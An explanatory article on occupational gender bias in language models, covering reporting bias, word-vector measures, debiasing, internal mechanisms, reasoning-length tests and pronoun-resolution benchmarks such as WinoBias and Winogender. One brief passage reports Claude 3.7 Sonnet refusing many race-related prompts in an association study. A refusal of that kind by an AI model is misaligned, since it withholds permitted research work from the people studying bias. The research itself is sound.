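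Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. LLaDA, one such model, proposes a word for every blank and by default keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. If it proposes the less likely pronoun, it is more likely to discard that proposal and draw again later. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which would lower the other pronoun's probability from 40% to 22%.

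Across the 60 occupations, a difference of 1 in LLaDA's own log-odds of a female protagonist became a difference of 1.80 in its stories, where faithful sampling would have kept it at 1. Most of the excess probably comes from the sampling temperature of 0.5, because a rule that ignored which word the model had drawn, at the same temperature, lowered the figure only to 1.52.

Amplifying the majority can't fully explain the default rule's effect. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a female manager, yet only 21% of its stories had one. Che and colleagues attribute such shifts to the order in which the model writes. When it first fills in the blanks it is most confident about, it tends to write words that lean male before it reaches the first pronoun. For prompts on which the model was evenly split, men were 55% of the protagonists when it wrote one word or word piece at a time, and 80% when it wrote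 four at once to save time.

### What writers leave unsaid

The proportions in text may differ from those in the world for reasons that have little to do with gender. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". Their fact-extraction software extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times.

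Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers give as much information as their listeners need and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that it is yellow, because they expect pencils to be yellow (at least in the United States). The maxim would also explain why writers tend to mention gender only when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse" and "female doctor".

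Phrases such as "female doctor" and "male nurse" change what a model learns about the plain job title. Suppose a text mentions 100 doctors, 20 of them women, and calls half of the women "female doctor". The text calls the other 10 women and the 80 men simply "doctor", so women are only 11% of that group. If 10 of 100 nurses are men and the text calls half of them "male nurse", women are 90% of all the nurses but 95% of those it calls simply "nurse". A model that uses the whole phrase will learn the 11% and 95% figures for the plain titles, which strengthens the stereotype for the titles that appear in most prompts.

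Reporting bias affects pronouns less than adjectives. Gordon and Van Durme point out that speakers can reveal information too obvious to state by taking it for granted. For example, "Both my legs hurt" shows that people have two legs, although nobody would announce it. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* that gendered pronouns work the same way, since a speaker who uses one takes the person's gender as already known.

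Reporting bias can also overrepresent exceptions. A town's first female fire chief may get more coverage than any of the men before her, which would raise the share of "she" near "fire chief" above women's share of the job. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that language models recover some of what writers leave unsaid but overestimate how plausible very rare things are. This finding isn't specific to gender, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger for occupations.

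Models reproduce the habit of remarking on exceptions to a stereotype. When Che and colleagues specified the protagonist's gender in the prompt, some of the stories included remarks that this gender was unusual. An instruction can therefore change the pronoun without removing the stereotype behind it.

### Rare words and rare names

When a text seldom mentions a group, it also gives a poor estimate of what the group is like. Valentini and colleagues give an approximate standard error for δ when a word is rare compared with the pronouns:

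√(1/a + 1/b)

where a is the number of times the word occurs near female terms and b the number near male ones. Suppose one job title occurs 900 times near female terms and 100 times near male ones, while a rarer title occurs 9 times and once. The ratio is 9 to 1 for both. For the first, the 95% confidence interval runs from the estimated multiplier divided by 1.2 to the multiplier times 1.2. For the second, the factor is about 8, so the data can hardly tell a strong association from none.

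The error in a word's estimated gender association comes mostly from the smaller of its male and female counts. In a text that mentions few women, this is usually the female count, so the association can be uncertain even for a common job. In the Pile, only 42% of distinct words occur near both "he" and "she", and δ is undefined for the rest.

Sampling error of this kind can go in either direction, so by itself it produces erratic associations more than stereotyped ones. But models represent words with similar uses in similar ways, so a model trained on few examples of "she" near "glazier" can use what it learned from text about plumbers and electricians. This makes up for missing data but may also give a rare job the stereotype of similar jobs.

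First names give some evidence on how models handle rarity. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, took 3,757 American first names and labelled each with the gender and racial group of most people who have it. In an open copy of GPT-2's training text, the median name occurred

- 13,593 times among white men's names
- 2,142 times among white women's names
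- 1,034 times among Black women's names
- 679 times among Hispanic women's names

Wolfe and Caliskan then put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much a model's internal representation of the name varied from sentence to sentence. In all four models they tested, the representations of rare names varied less, with correlations between frequency and sameness from −0.52 to −0.76. The surrounding sentence seems to have less effect on how a model represents a rarely mentioned person. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the few sentences containing each rare name too closely. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) corrected a programming error, which removed part of the evidence for overfitting but didn't affect the finding that representations of rare names vary less.

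More mentions didn't make names less stereotyped, however. In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more closely the model associated it with family than with career (a correlation of −0.55). XLNet showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and GPT-2 and T5 showed almost none. A model trained on more text about women can thus learn that text's associations more strongly. Similarly, tripling the passages about women in the worked example didn't change any of the multipliers.

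### Whole contexts

The formula for δ uses one word near the pronoun, while a model uses all the text before the pronoun. Even the overall ratio of "she" to "he" depends on the context. By Tan and Celis's counts, a word with no association would get "she" about 42% of the time in BooksCorpus and 23% in the 1 Billion Word Benchmark. A model may therefore start from a more even ratio when the text opens like a novel than when it opens like a news report.

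One also cannot simply add up the δ scores of all the words in a sentence, because words like "hospital" and "doctor" often occur together, and adding both scores would count some of the same evidence twice. Models also prefer one pronoun in sentences whose words have almost no gender association. Some models trained on the Pile prefer "she" in such sentences, although "he" is far more common in the Pile.

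Kumar and colleagues tested how stable the association between a job and a gender is when the context changes. They gave models sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair" and had them choose a masculine or feminine pronoun for the blank. Without further context, the choices correlated with survey ratings of how feminine people consider each role. They then added a preceding sentence with a pronoun for the other person, here the customer. Although the customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's, the correlation with the ratings weakened or disappeared, and the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the pronoun chosen for the mechanic.

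The first pronoun influenced the models' later choices beyond any tendency to repeat it. Kumar and colleagues used a test that allows for the earlier pronoun uniformly raising or lowering a fixed probability of "she" for the mechanic. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the choice still depended on the earlier pronoun in a way that no such shift could explain.

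## Measurements inside models: word vectors, components and reasoning

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers before it predicts the next word, and researchers can look for gender in those numbers directly. The earliest studies used word vectors, also called word embeddings, which Bailey and colleagues later used to compare "person" with "man". A program makes these vectors by giving every word a random list of numbers, then going through a large body of text a few words at a time and adjusting each word's list to better predict the words around it. The list for "nurse" therefore becomes more similar to the list for "she" if the two words appear near similar words, even if they never appear in the same sentence.

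### A direction for gender

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction from "he" toward "she". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) measured how far job titles lie along this direction, using vectors of 300 numbers per word made from Google News articles. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were furthest toward "she", and maestro and skipper were furthest toward "he". The jobs' positions correlated with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the jobs were, with a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The positions also had a correlation of 0.81 with those from vectors made by a different program from web pages.

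The average job leaned only slightly toward either gender. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine similarity with the gender direction averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.05 expected for random directions in 300 dimensions. The evidence for a stereotype therefore comes more from the order of the jobs along the gender direction than from the size of the typical lean.

Word vectors partly avoid the problem that writers remark on exceptions. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to the female words because it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears.

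Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test to word vectors. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they tend to be faster when men share a key with career words and women with family words than the other way round. The version for vectors replaces speed with cosine similarity. Each name w gets a score for how much closer it is to career words than to family words:

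s(w) = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

The test then compares the two groups of names:

d = [average s(men's names) − average s(women's names)] / standard deviation of s over all the names

To check whether chance could produce the result, researchers shuffle the names between the groups many times and recompute the difference.

Caliskan and colleagues also compared vectors with employment figures. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the gender association of each job correlated very closely with the gender balance of its workforce. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg and colleagues (2018) extended the comparison over time, using vectors from a century of text. They found that changes in the vectors tracked changes in who did which jobs.

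The values of d may be too high. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that later researchers proved that the test systematically overestimates bias. But overestimation alone wouldn't make the order of the jobs match employment figures, so that match is stronger evidence than any single value of d.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse"

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the closest word, which is "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the same arithmetic completes "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They also had a program generate 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he". At least five of ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, including "nurse"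 and "surgeon", and at least five judged 72 pairs appropriate, including "queen" and "king".

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) traced a flaw in the doctor example to the software. The usual code excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, so the answer can never be "doctor", even if that is the closest word. With this rule, the Google News vectors complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "gynecologist" and "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse". Without the rule, both give "doctor", and the programmer analogy likewise gives "computer programmer".

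This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the rule, the program also tends to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Getting "doctor" without the rule therefore doesn't show that the word is neutral, and getting another word when the rule excludes "doctor" doesn't show that it is male.

The answers are also hard to interpret. "Gynecologist" may reflect the gender of the patients and not of the doctors, since the same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a second formula, which limits how far apart two paired words may be. Depending on that limit, the woman's counterpart of "doctor" is "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "woman". Nissim and colleagues add that people tend to report the answers they expected to find. One team accidentally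 reversed its question about race and crime and still picked an answer that seemed to confirm the bias it was looking for.

These objections don't apply to the ranking of jobs between "he" and "she", because no answers are forbidden and the researchers don't choose which result to show.

### Removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They combined ten pairs such as "she" and "he" into a single gender direction, g, and subtracted the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along it:

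w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the vectors and made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" symmetrical, so that "babysit" would be equally close to both.

Two gender-neutral words can also be similar partly because both are associated with the same gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five jobs nearest the softball end of the scale between the two sports, but "bookkeeper", which had also leaned female, still was.

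In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender bias from word vectors and found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still showed which gender each had leaned toward. The methods had mostly just kept the bias from showing up in the measure used to define it. This is expected if "nurse" and "receptionist" lose the same gender component and remain close together.

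### How gender forms during training

Language models also have word vectors, in their first layer, which develop along with the rest of the model. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, trained a small LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies during training. For each copy, they trained a simple classifier to tell female from male words by their vectors, using 82 pairs such as "daughter" and "son".

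The classifier was right about 85% of the time after the model's first pass through the text, and 93% after three passes. Most of the information became concentrated in one position of the vector. From about the fourth pass, a classifier using only that position was right about 90% of the time. The number there mainly separated female words from all others, while the information that identified male words was spread over the rest of the vector. Van der Wal and colleagues link this to the masculine default, because the model predicts a feminine word only when there is explicit evidence for one.

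Some job titles began to lean male or female earlier than others. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, leaned female earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. At first, a job title's frequency best predicted how strongly it leaned. Later, the lean correlated at about 0.4 with the shares of men and women in the job in the United States, although the model had never received those figures. The best measure taken from the text, the difference between a job title's PMI with male words and its PMI with female words, correlated at 0.33 with the same figures.

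To test whether the word vectors affect later processing, the researchers compared the model's internal states after whole sentences. For example, they checked whether its state after a sentence about a guitar-playing janitor was closer to its state after the same sentence about a man or about a woman. By the end of training, a job's gender lean in this test correlated at 0.6 with its lean in the word vectors. To remove gender from the vectors, the researchers then repeatedly found the direction that best separated female from male words and subtracted it. Three rounds greatly reduced the bias in the sentence test while barely harming the model's predictions, so the vectors influence later processing.

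Both measurements are internal, because even in the sentence test the model never writes a pronoun. One round of removal reduced the female lean in the vectors and increased the male lean, but in the sentence test it reduced the male lean more than the female lean. Van der Wal and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

### Swapping activations

Most current models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones. After "The nurse said that", the model predicts the next word at the position of "that", so attention heads must copy whatever gender the model associates with "nurse" to that position.

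Researchers can find these heads by transplanting numbers from one run of the model to another. They run the model on "The man said that" and save the output of one head. They then run it on "The nurse said that", but replace that head's output with the saved one. If "he" becomes more likely, the head carries information about gender. Vig and colleagues, who introduced the method for gender bias, measure the effect with the ratio

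r = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

The head's effect is r after the swap divided by r before it, minus 1, averaged over many sentences. Suppose "he" has a probability of 10% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 60%, so r is 1/6. If the swap changes these to 20% and 40%, r triples to 1/2, and the effect for this sentence is 2.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) applied three versions of this idea to the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 144 attention heads. The 5,083 test sentences combined 299 professions with 17 templates. The three methods agreed on five of the top ten heads. Most of the heads were in the final layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used pronoun-resolution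 sentences, in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. Which heads matter may therefore depend on the kind of sentence.

The replacement sentences contain "man" or "woman", so the swaps detect heads that carry information about gender, whether it comes from a stereotype or is stated in the text. The model could use the same heads to write "he" after "The man said that". Disabling them might then make the model worse at choosing correct pronouns as well as reducing stereotyped ones.

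### When the text states the pronoun

Trinley and colleagues tested this conflict between stated and stereotyped pronouns with texts that, for example, introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. People make almost no errors on such texts. Llama 3.1 70B got 90% right when the technician was the only person and 49% when the text also mentioned someone else. Gemma 2 9B fell from 94% to 80%.

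There are three ways a model might fill the blank:

- by binding, which keeps the technician together with the stated pronoun and gives "they"
- by recency, which repeats the latest pronoun and gives "she"
- by stereotype, which uses the pronoun the model associates with technicians and usually gives "he"

Trinley and colleagues determined each model's stereotypes by recording which pronoun it preferred for each of 60 jobs when the text gave no pronoun. Seven of the ten models preferred "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. The exceptions were the two smallest OLMo 2 models, which preferred the same pronoun for both jobs, and Llama 3.1 70B.

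Llama 3.1 70B tended to use "they" for doctors, surgeons, engineers and plumbers, and "she" for nurses, librarians, receptionists and secretaries. "They" had replaced "he" but not "she", so the jobs were still sorted by stereotype. Counting only how often the model used "he" would not reveal this.

Trinley and colleagues then looked for the three mechanisms inside six of the models. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, and a mechanism may be spread across all of them. The researchers used a method that learns to recombine the numbers so that a small group of the new ones captures a single mechanism. They then copied that group from the model's state on one text into its state on another. If the group captures recency, for example, the model's answer should switch to the latest pronoun in the first text. At the best layer for each mechanism, the answer changed as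 predicted in 60% to 100% of cases. Binding and stereotype used overlapping groups of numbers, while recency used a separate group.

They also combined the mechanisms in a simple formula, which gives each pronoun a score:

score = binding weight (if it is the stated pronoun) + recency weight (if it is the latest pronoun) + stereotype weight (if it is the stereotypical pronoun)

The formula turns the scores into probabilities, and Trinley and colleagues compared these with each model's own probabilities on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full formula scored between 0.915 and 0.995 across the ten models. Leaving out binding made little difference, and raised the score for one OLMo 2 model from 0.953 to 0.975. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered scores most, and took the smaller Qwen model from 0.915 to 0.700. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on recency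 and stereotype. High scores are easy to get on this scale, though, since the formula with only binding still scored at least 0.86 for the other nine models.

Experiments on attention heads gave larger effects. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, disabling 11 heads that link a job to its pronoun reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by 7 points. In the smaller Qwen model, disabling a single head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. These figures come from only 50 texts each. Trinley and colleagues argue that the models use the same heads for the stereotype as for linking a job to its pronoun, which would make it hard to disable the stereotype without also losing the pronoun stated in the text.

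### Reasoning about pairings that contradict a stereotype

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers can also measure. Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test to these steps in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025), a preprint of a study that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They counted reasoning tokens, the words and word pieces in the steps. When people take the test, slower answers suggest that a pairing goes against an association, and Lee and Lai treated longer reasoning the same way.

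Each prompt listed men's and women's names and words for career and family. It then gave the model a name to sort, such as "Steve", with an instruction either to put men under career and women under family or to do the reverse. The instruction determined the correct answer, so only the length of the reasoning could reveal an association. In two similar tests, the model sorted gendered words such as "brother" and "she" instead of names, under mathematics or arts in one test and science or arts in the other.

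The table gives the difference in length in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean longer reasoning when the instruction contradicted the stereotype.

| Model | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.64 | −0.74 | −0.56 |

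For career and family, o3-mini used 99 tokens on average when the instruction contradicted the stereotype and 70 when it matched. OpenAI reports these counts only in multiples of 64, so the averages are rough, but the rounding applies to both instructions.

Four of the models, all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also wrote much more when they had to sort flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. For Qwen-3 8B, this difference was 1.45. The extra reasoning seems to be a general response to instructions that go against familiar associations, including gender stereotypes.

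Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less when the instruction contradicted a gender stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is probably the cause, because it refused many prompts about race and often discussed bias in its reasoning. Refusals can't explain the gender results, since it refused only 13 of the gender prompts and the main analysis excluded refusals. Lee and Lai also found that the content of the reasoning didn't readily account for the differences in length, so the reversal remains unexplained.

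The length of a model's reasoning is an uncertain measure of its effort. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a model's reasoning text may have no link to its final output. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation for long reasoning in *The First Impression Problem*. They found it when a model's immediate guess conflicts with its later steps. A first guess that "Steve" belongs with "career" would produce the pattern Lee and Lai observed.

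Longer reasoning doesn't always make answers more stereotyped. In Lee and Lai's *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), turning reasoning on reduced bias on association tests by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied between models and topics. Lee and Lai didn't test job titles, so their results don't show how a reasoning model would choose a pronoun for a nurse.

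### From an internal score to a written pronoun

Bias scores from inside a model can fail to predict bias in what a system does. Van der Wal and colleagues report that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found no correlation between bias in word vectors and bias in several tasks that used them. Other researchers, however, have changed the word vectors in software that rates the sentiment of text and so reduced its racial bias. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the link between bias inside a model and bias in its use may depend on the bias measure, the model's design, the task and the stage of training.

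A job's position between "he" and "she" in word vectors can be only weakly linked to the pronoun a model writes. One reason is that the position ranks the job relative to other jobs but leaves out the overall ratio of "he" to "she", which also affects the pronoun. The surrounding text can also outweigh the job title, as when a model repeats the latest pronoun. Activation swaps measure behaviour more directly, because they track the change in the probabilities of "he" and "she", but only for the sentences tested.

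A model can also reproduce a stereotype that it labels as wrong. Lee and Lai describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 completed a sentence comparing nurses with surgeons. It tended to make the nurses women and the surgeons men, but judged such sentences "wrong" when asked to evaluate them. In another study they cite, the more strongly models paired names with stereotyped words, the more biased their decisions tended to be in separate tests. An association that a model rejects when asked about it directly can therefore still affect its decisions in tasks that don't mention stereotypes.

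## Controlled sentences: which pronoun, which person

Researchers can test for a stereotype in a model's output by changing only the job title or the pronoun in a sentence. In sentence completion, the model gets a text that names a job, such as "The nurse said that", and continues it with a gendered word. In pronoun resolution, the text contains the pronoun, and the model identifies whom it refers to, as in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late".

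These designs measure different things. A model that strongly prefers "he" for everyone will also write "he" for a nurse, so its completions reflect both its overall preference and the gender it associates with the job. When a sentence has two jobs and one pronoun, a general preference for "he" favours neither job, and the model's choice depends mainly on which job it associates more strongly with that pronoun.

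### Completing a sentence about a job

In an early completion test, OpenAI gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that a male word such as "man" was more likely to follow than a female one for 83% of them. Male words were more likely for legislators, bankers, masons and sheriffs, and female words for midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers.

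The paper also gives an average over the occupations:

average of log [ P(female word) / P(male word) ]

- "The detective was a": −1.11
- "The competent detective was a": −2.14
- "The incompetent detective was a": −1.15

If these are natural logarithms, a female word was typically a third as likely as a male one. After "competent" it was about an eighth as likely, while "incompetent" made almost no difference.

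Neither the 83% nor the −1.11 separates the lean due to the jobs from the lean due to the overall pronoun ratio. The template may also add a male lean, since "was a man" can begin phrases such as "was a man of few words", which writers use less often about women. The ranking of the jobs by lean is better evidence of a stereotype. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports an average of −0.77 on the same test for a later model, which also leaned male, but less.

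Some scores also don't show how unnatural the completion is. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes one such score. Researchers give the model the opening "accountant is", add up the probabilities of eleven male words, from "he" to "masculinities", do the same for eleven female words, and rescale the two totals to sum to 100%. If the male words had a combined probability of 0.02% and the female words 0.01%, the model would count as 67% male, although it would almost never write any of these words next.

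Letting the model write freely and then counting its pronouns avoids this problem. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) had 22 models continue sentences such as "My friend is a doctor", using 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated jobs. With this method, several models favoured "she". Claude 4 Sonnet used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. Llama 4, Vicuna and Zephyr also favoured "she", while Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral used "he" and "she" more evenly.

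Shan and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected for the earlier male bias. They didn't compare models before and after post-training, so this is a guess, and the word "friend" may also have affected the pronouns. An average over 80 jobs also doesn't show whether the models still use female pronouns more often for nurses than for electricians.

Their score for occupations doesn't show this either. For each job it is

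1 − Σ (share of pronoun set g − 1/G)²

where G is the number of pronoun sets. These include "he", "she" and eight newer sets such as "xe" and "thon", but not "they", which the researchers left out of this score. A model that always uses the same pronoun for a job scores about 0.1, and one that splits evenly between "he" and "she" scores about 0.6. A model that writes "he" for every worker therefore gets the same score as one that writes "he" for every doctor and "she" for every nurse. A perfect score would require using "thon" as often as "she".

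The full index averages seven measures, several of which concern pronouns that the prompt provides. None of the models used a newer pronoun unprompted, and they rarely used "they" more than 10% of the time for jobs. When the prompt contained a pronoun, Claude 4 Sonnet continued with the same set 75% of the time on average, and GPT-2 22%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did poorly partly because almost half of its continuations had no pronoun, which counts as a failure here but is often a sensible way to write. Changing the pronouns in mathematics problems hardly affected most models' accuracy.

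### Deciding whom "she" refers to

The best-known tests of pronoun resolution follow a pattern called the Winograd schema. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings, so the reader has to know how objects fit in containers.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used this pattern for WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 jobs. Each sentence has one job that US labour statistics show as mostly male and one that they show as mostly female. For example, "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" is about an overwhelmed physician, and changing "he" to "she" doesn't alter that. The version with "he" is pro-stereotypical and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. The score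 is

accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences − accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences

Here is how three ways of answering would score on this pair:

| How the model answers | With "he" | With "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning | Physician (right) | Physician (right) | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| By stereotype | Physician (right) | Secretary (wrong) | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| Always "secretary" | Secretary (wrong) | Secretary (wrong) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

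A score of zero can therefore mean perfect understanding or none, so it is only informative alongside the accuracy itself.

In other WinoBias sentences, grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can't refer to the secretary, because English would then need "himself".

Zhao and colleagues tested three programs built specifically for pronoun resolution. When the answer depended on meaning, the best program had an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 76 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 49 on anti-stereotypical ones. When grammar determined the answer, it scored 89 and 75. The same program lost only half a point on ordinary text when the researchers swapped the genders of everyone in it. WinoBias deliberately leaves out most of the clues to who is who that ordinary text contains, so its scores show what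 a program does when it has little else to go on. They probably overstate how often a stereotype misleads a program in practice.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar test, Winogender, at about the same time. Each sentence has only one job title, and the other person is a participant, such as the passenger a paramedic tries to revive. The 720 sentences cover 60 jobs and use "he", "she" and "they". Ten crowdworkers read each sentence, and the majority agreed with the intended answer for all but two sentences.

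Because only one person in a Winogender sentence has a job title, the test can also detect a general assumption that workers are men. All three programs that Rudinger and colleagues tested linked "he" to the worker more often than "she". A program based on handwritten rules linked "he" to the worker 72% of the time and "she" 29% of the time, while a neural network did so 87% and 80% of the time. The worker was the right answer half the time, so the neural network also chose the worker too often with both pronouns.

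The results for "manager" show how a gender imbalance can grow between the workforce, written text, and a program's output. Women were 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only about 5% of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news. None of the three programs ever linked "she" to the manager. A program that always picks the likelier person can exclude a minority entirely, as can a language model that always picks the likelier pronoun.

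Rudinger and colleagues warn that Winogender can reveal bias but can't prove that a system has none. *WinoPron* (2024) found that 89 of Winogender's 120 templates test subject pronouns such as "he" and only 4 test object pronouns such as "him". Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that adding an explicit instruction changed between 9% and 32% of the Winogender decisions made by reward models, which rate answers during post-training.

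### Newer models on old tests

General-purpose language models can take these tests without special training, though early ones did badly. GPT-3 got 64% of the Winogender answers right, compared with about half for guessing. When the pronoun referred to the worker, it was correct 82% of the time with female pronouns and 77% with male ones. Since it did much better on these sentences than overall, it may simply have favoured the job title as an answer.

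In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered 12% of pro-stereotypical questions and 34% of anti-stereotypical ones, while GPT-4 wrongly answered 8% and 26%. GPT-4 was less biased as measured by the gap between the two error rates, which fell from 22 points to 18, but more biased as measured by their ratio, which rose from 2.8 to 3.2.

More recently, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable models in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*. They also added mistakes typical of English learners to the test sentences, such as wrong prepositions and verb forms. Learners' errors usually affect 10% to 20% of the words they write. The table gives the WinoBias score in percentage points.

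| Model | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 9.2 | 10.4 |

Some models tend to choose the first answer, so the researchers presented the two answers in both orders and sampled five responses for each. The errors raised the scores mainly by making models rely more on the stereotype in anti-stereotypical sentences. Marcuzzi and colleagues think this happens when errors interfere with comprehension. The larger Qwen models had smaller gaps, which fits this explanation, since a model that interprets the sentence correctly should rely less on a stereotype.

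Both tests have been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen the sentences in training. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about Winogender. Memorised answers would make a model look less biased than it is, so a small gap on these tests is weaker evidence than a large one. Learners' errors might make it harder for a model to recall a memorised sentence, which could explain part of the rise in the table.

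### Sentences with no right answer

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) used 15 newly written sentences to avoid memorised answers. In each, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Each sentence had four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with either pronoun. A model that always chose the subject of the sentence, or always chose the nurse as the junior person, would give the same answer for "he" and "she". If changing only the pronoun changes the answer, the model must be using an assumption about gender.

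All four models tested matched pronouns to jobs by stereotype. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was feminine, and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male job when it was masculine. Only 5% of their answers mentioned that the pronoun was ambiguous.

Kotek and colleagues conclude that models confine women to a narrower range of jobs than men. A shortage of women in the training text could produce the same asymmetry. In the earlier worked example with one "she" for every three uses of "he", "she" had a probability of 10% near "doctor" and 75% near "nurse". If either person is equally likely to be late, then

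- "she" favours the nurse by 75 to 10, or 7.5 to 1
- "he" favours the doctor by 90 to 25, or 3.6 to 1

These ratios are close to the measured figures, if one reads those as the odds of one job against the other. The closeness is partly luck, because the example's numbers are invented. If the text had equal numbers of "he" and "she" and the same associations, the two ratios would swap, and "he" would become the stronger clue. The example therefore shows that the asymmetry needn't come from stronger stereotypes about women.

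The models could use gender correctly when the sentence stated it. Given "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", they matched the pronoun to the right name 97% to 99% of the time. Three of the four mostly answered yes when asked whether the pronoun in an ambiguous sentence could refer to the other person. Their explanations were less reliable. One described the nurse as "the only female person mentioned". Another added a husband for the fashion model so that "he" could refer to someone other than the film director.

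Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with survey ratings and employment figures. For "he", the choices correlated more strongly with the ratings (rank correlation 0.67) than with the employment figures (0.50). For "she", the difference was small (0.49 against 0.46). The researchers had chosen the jobs based on their ratings, so the comparison may have favoured the ratings.

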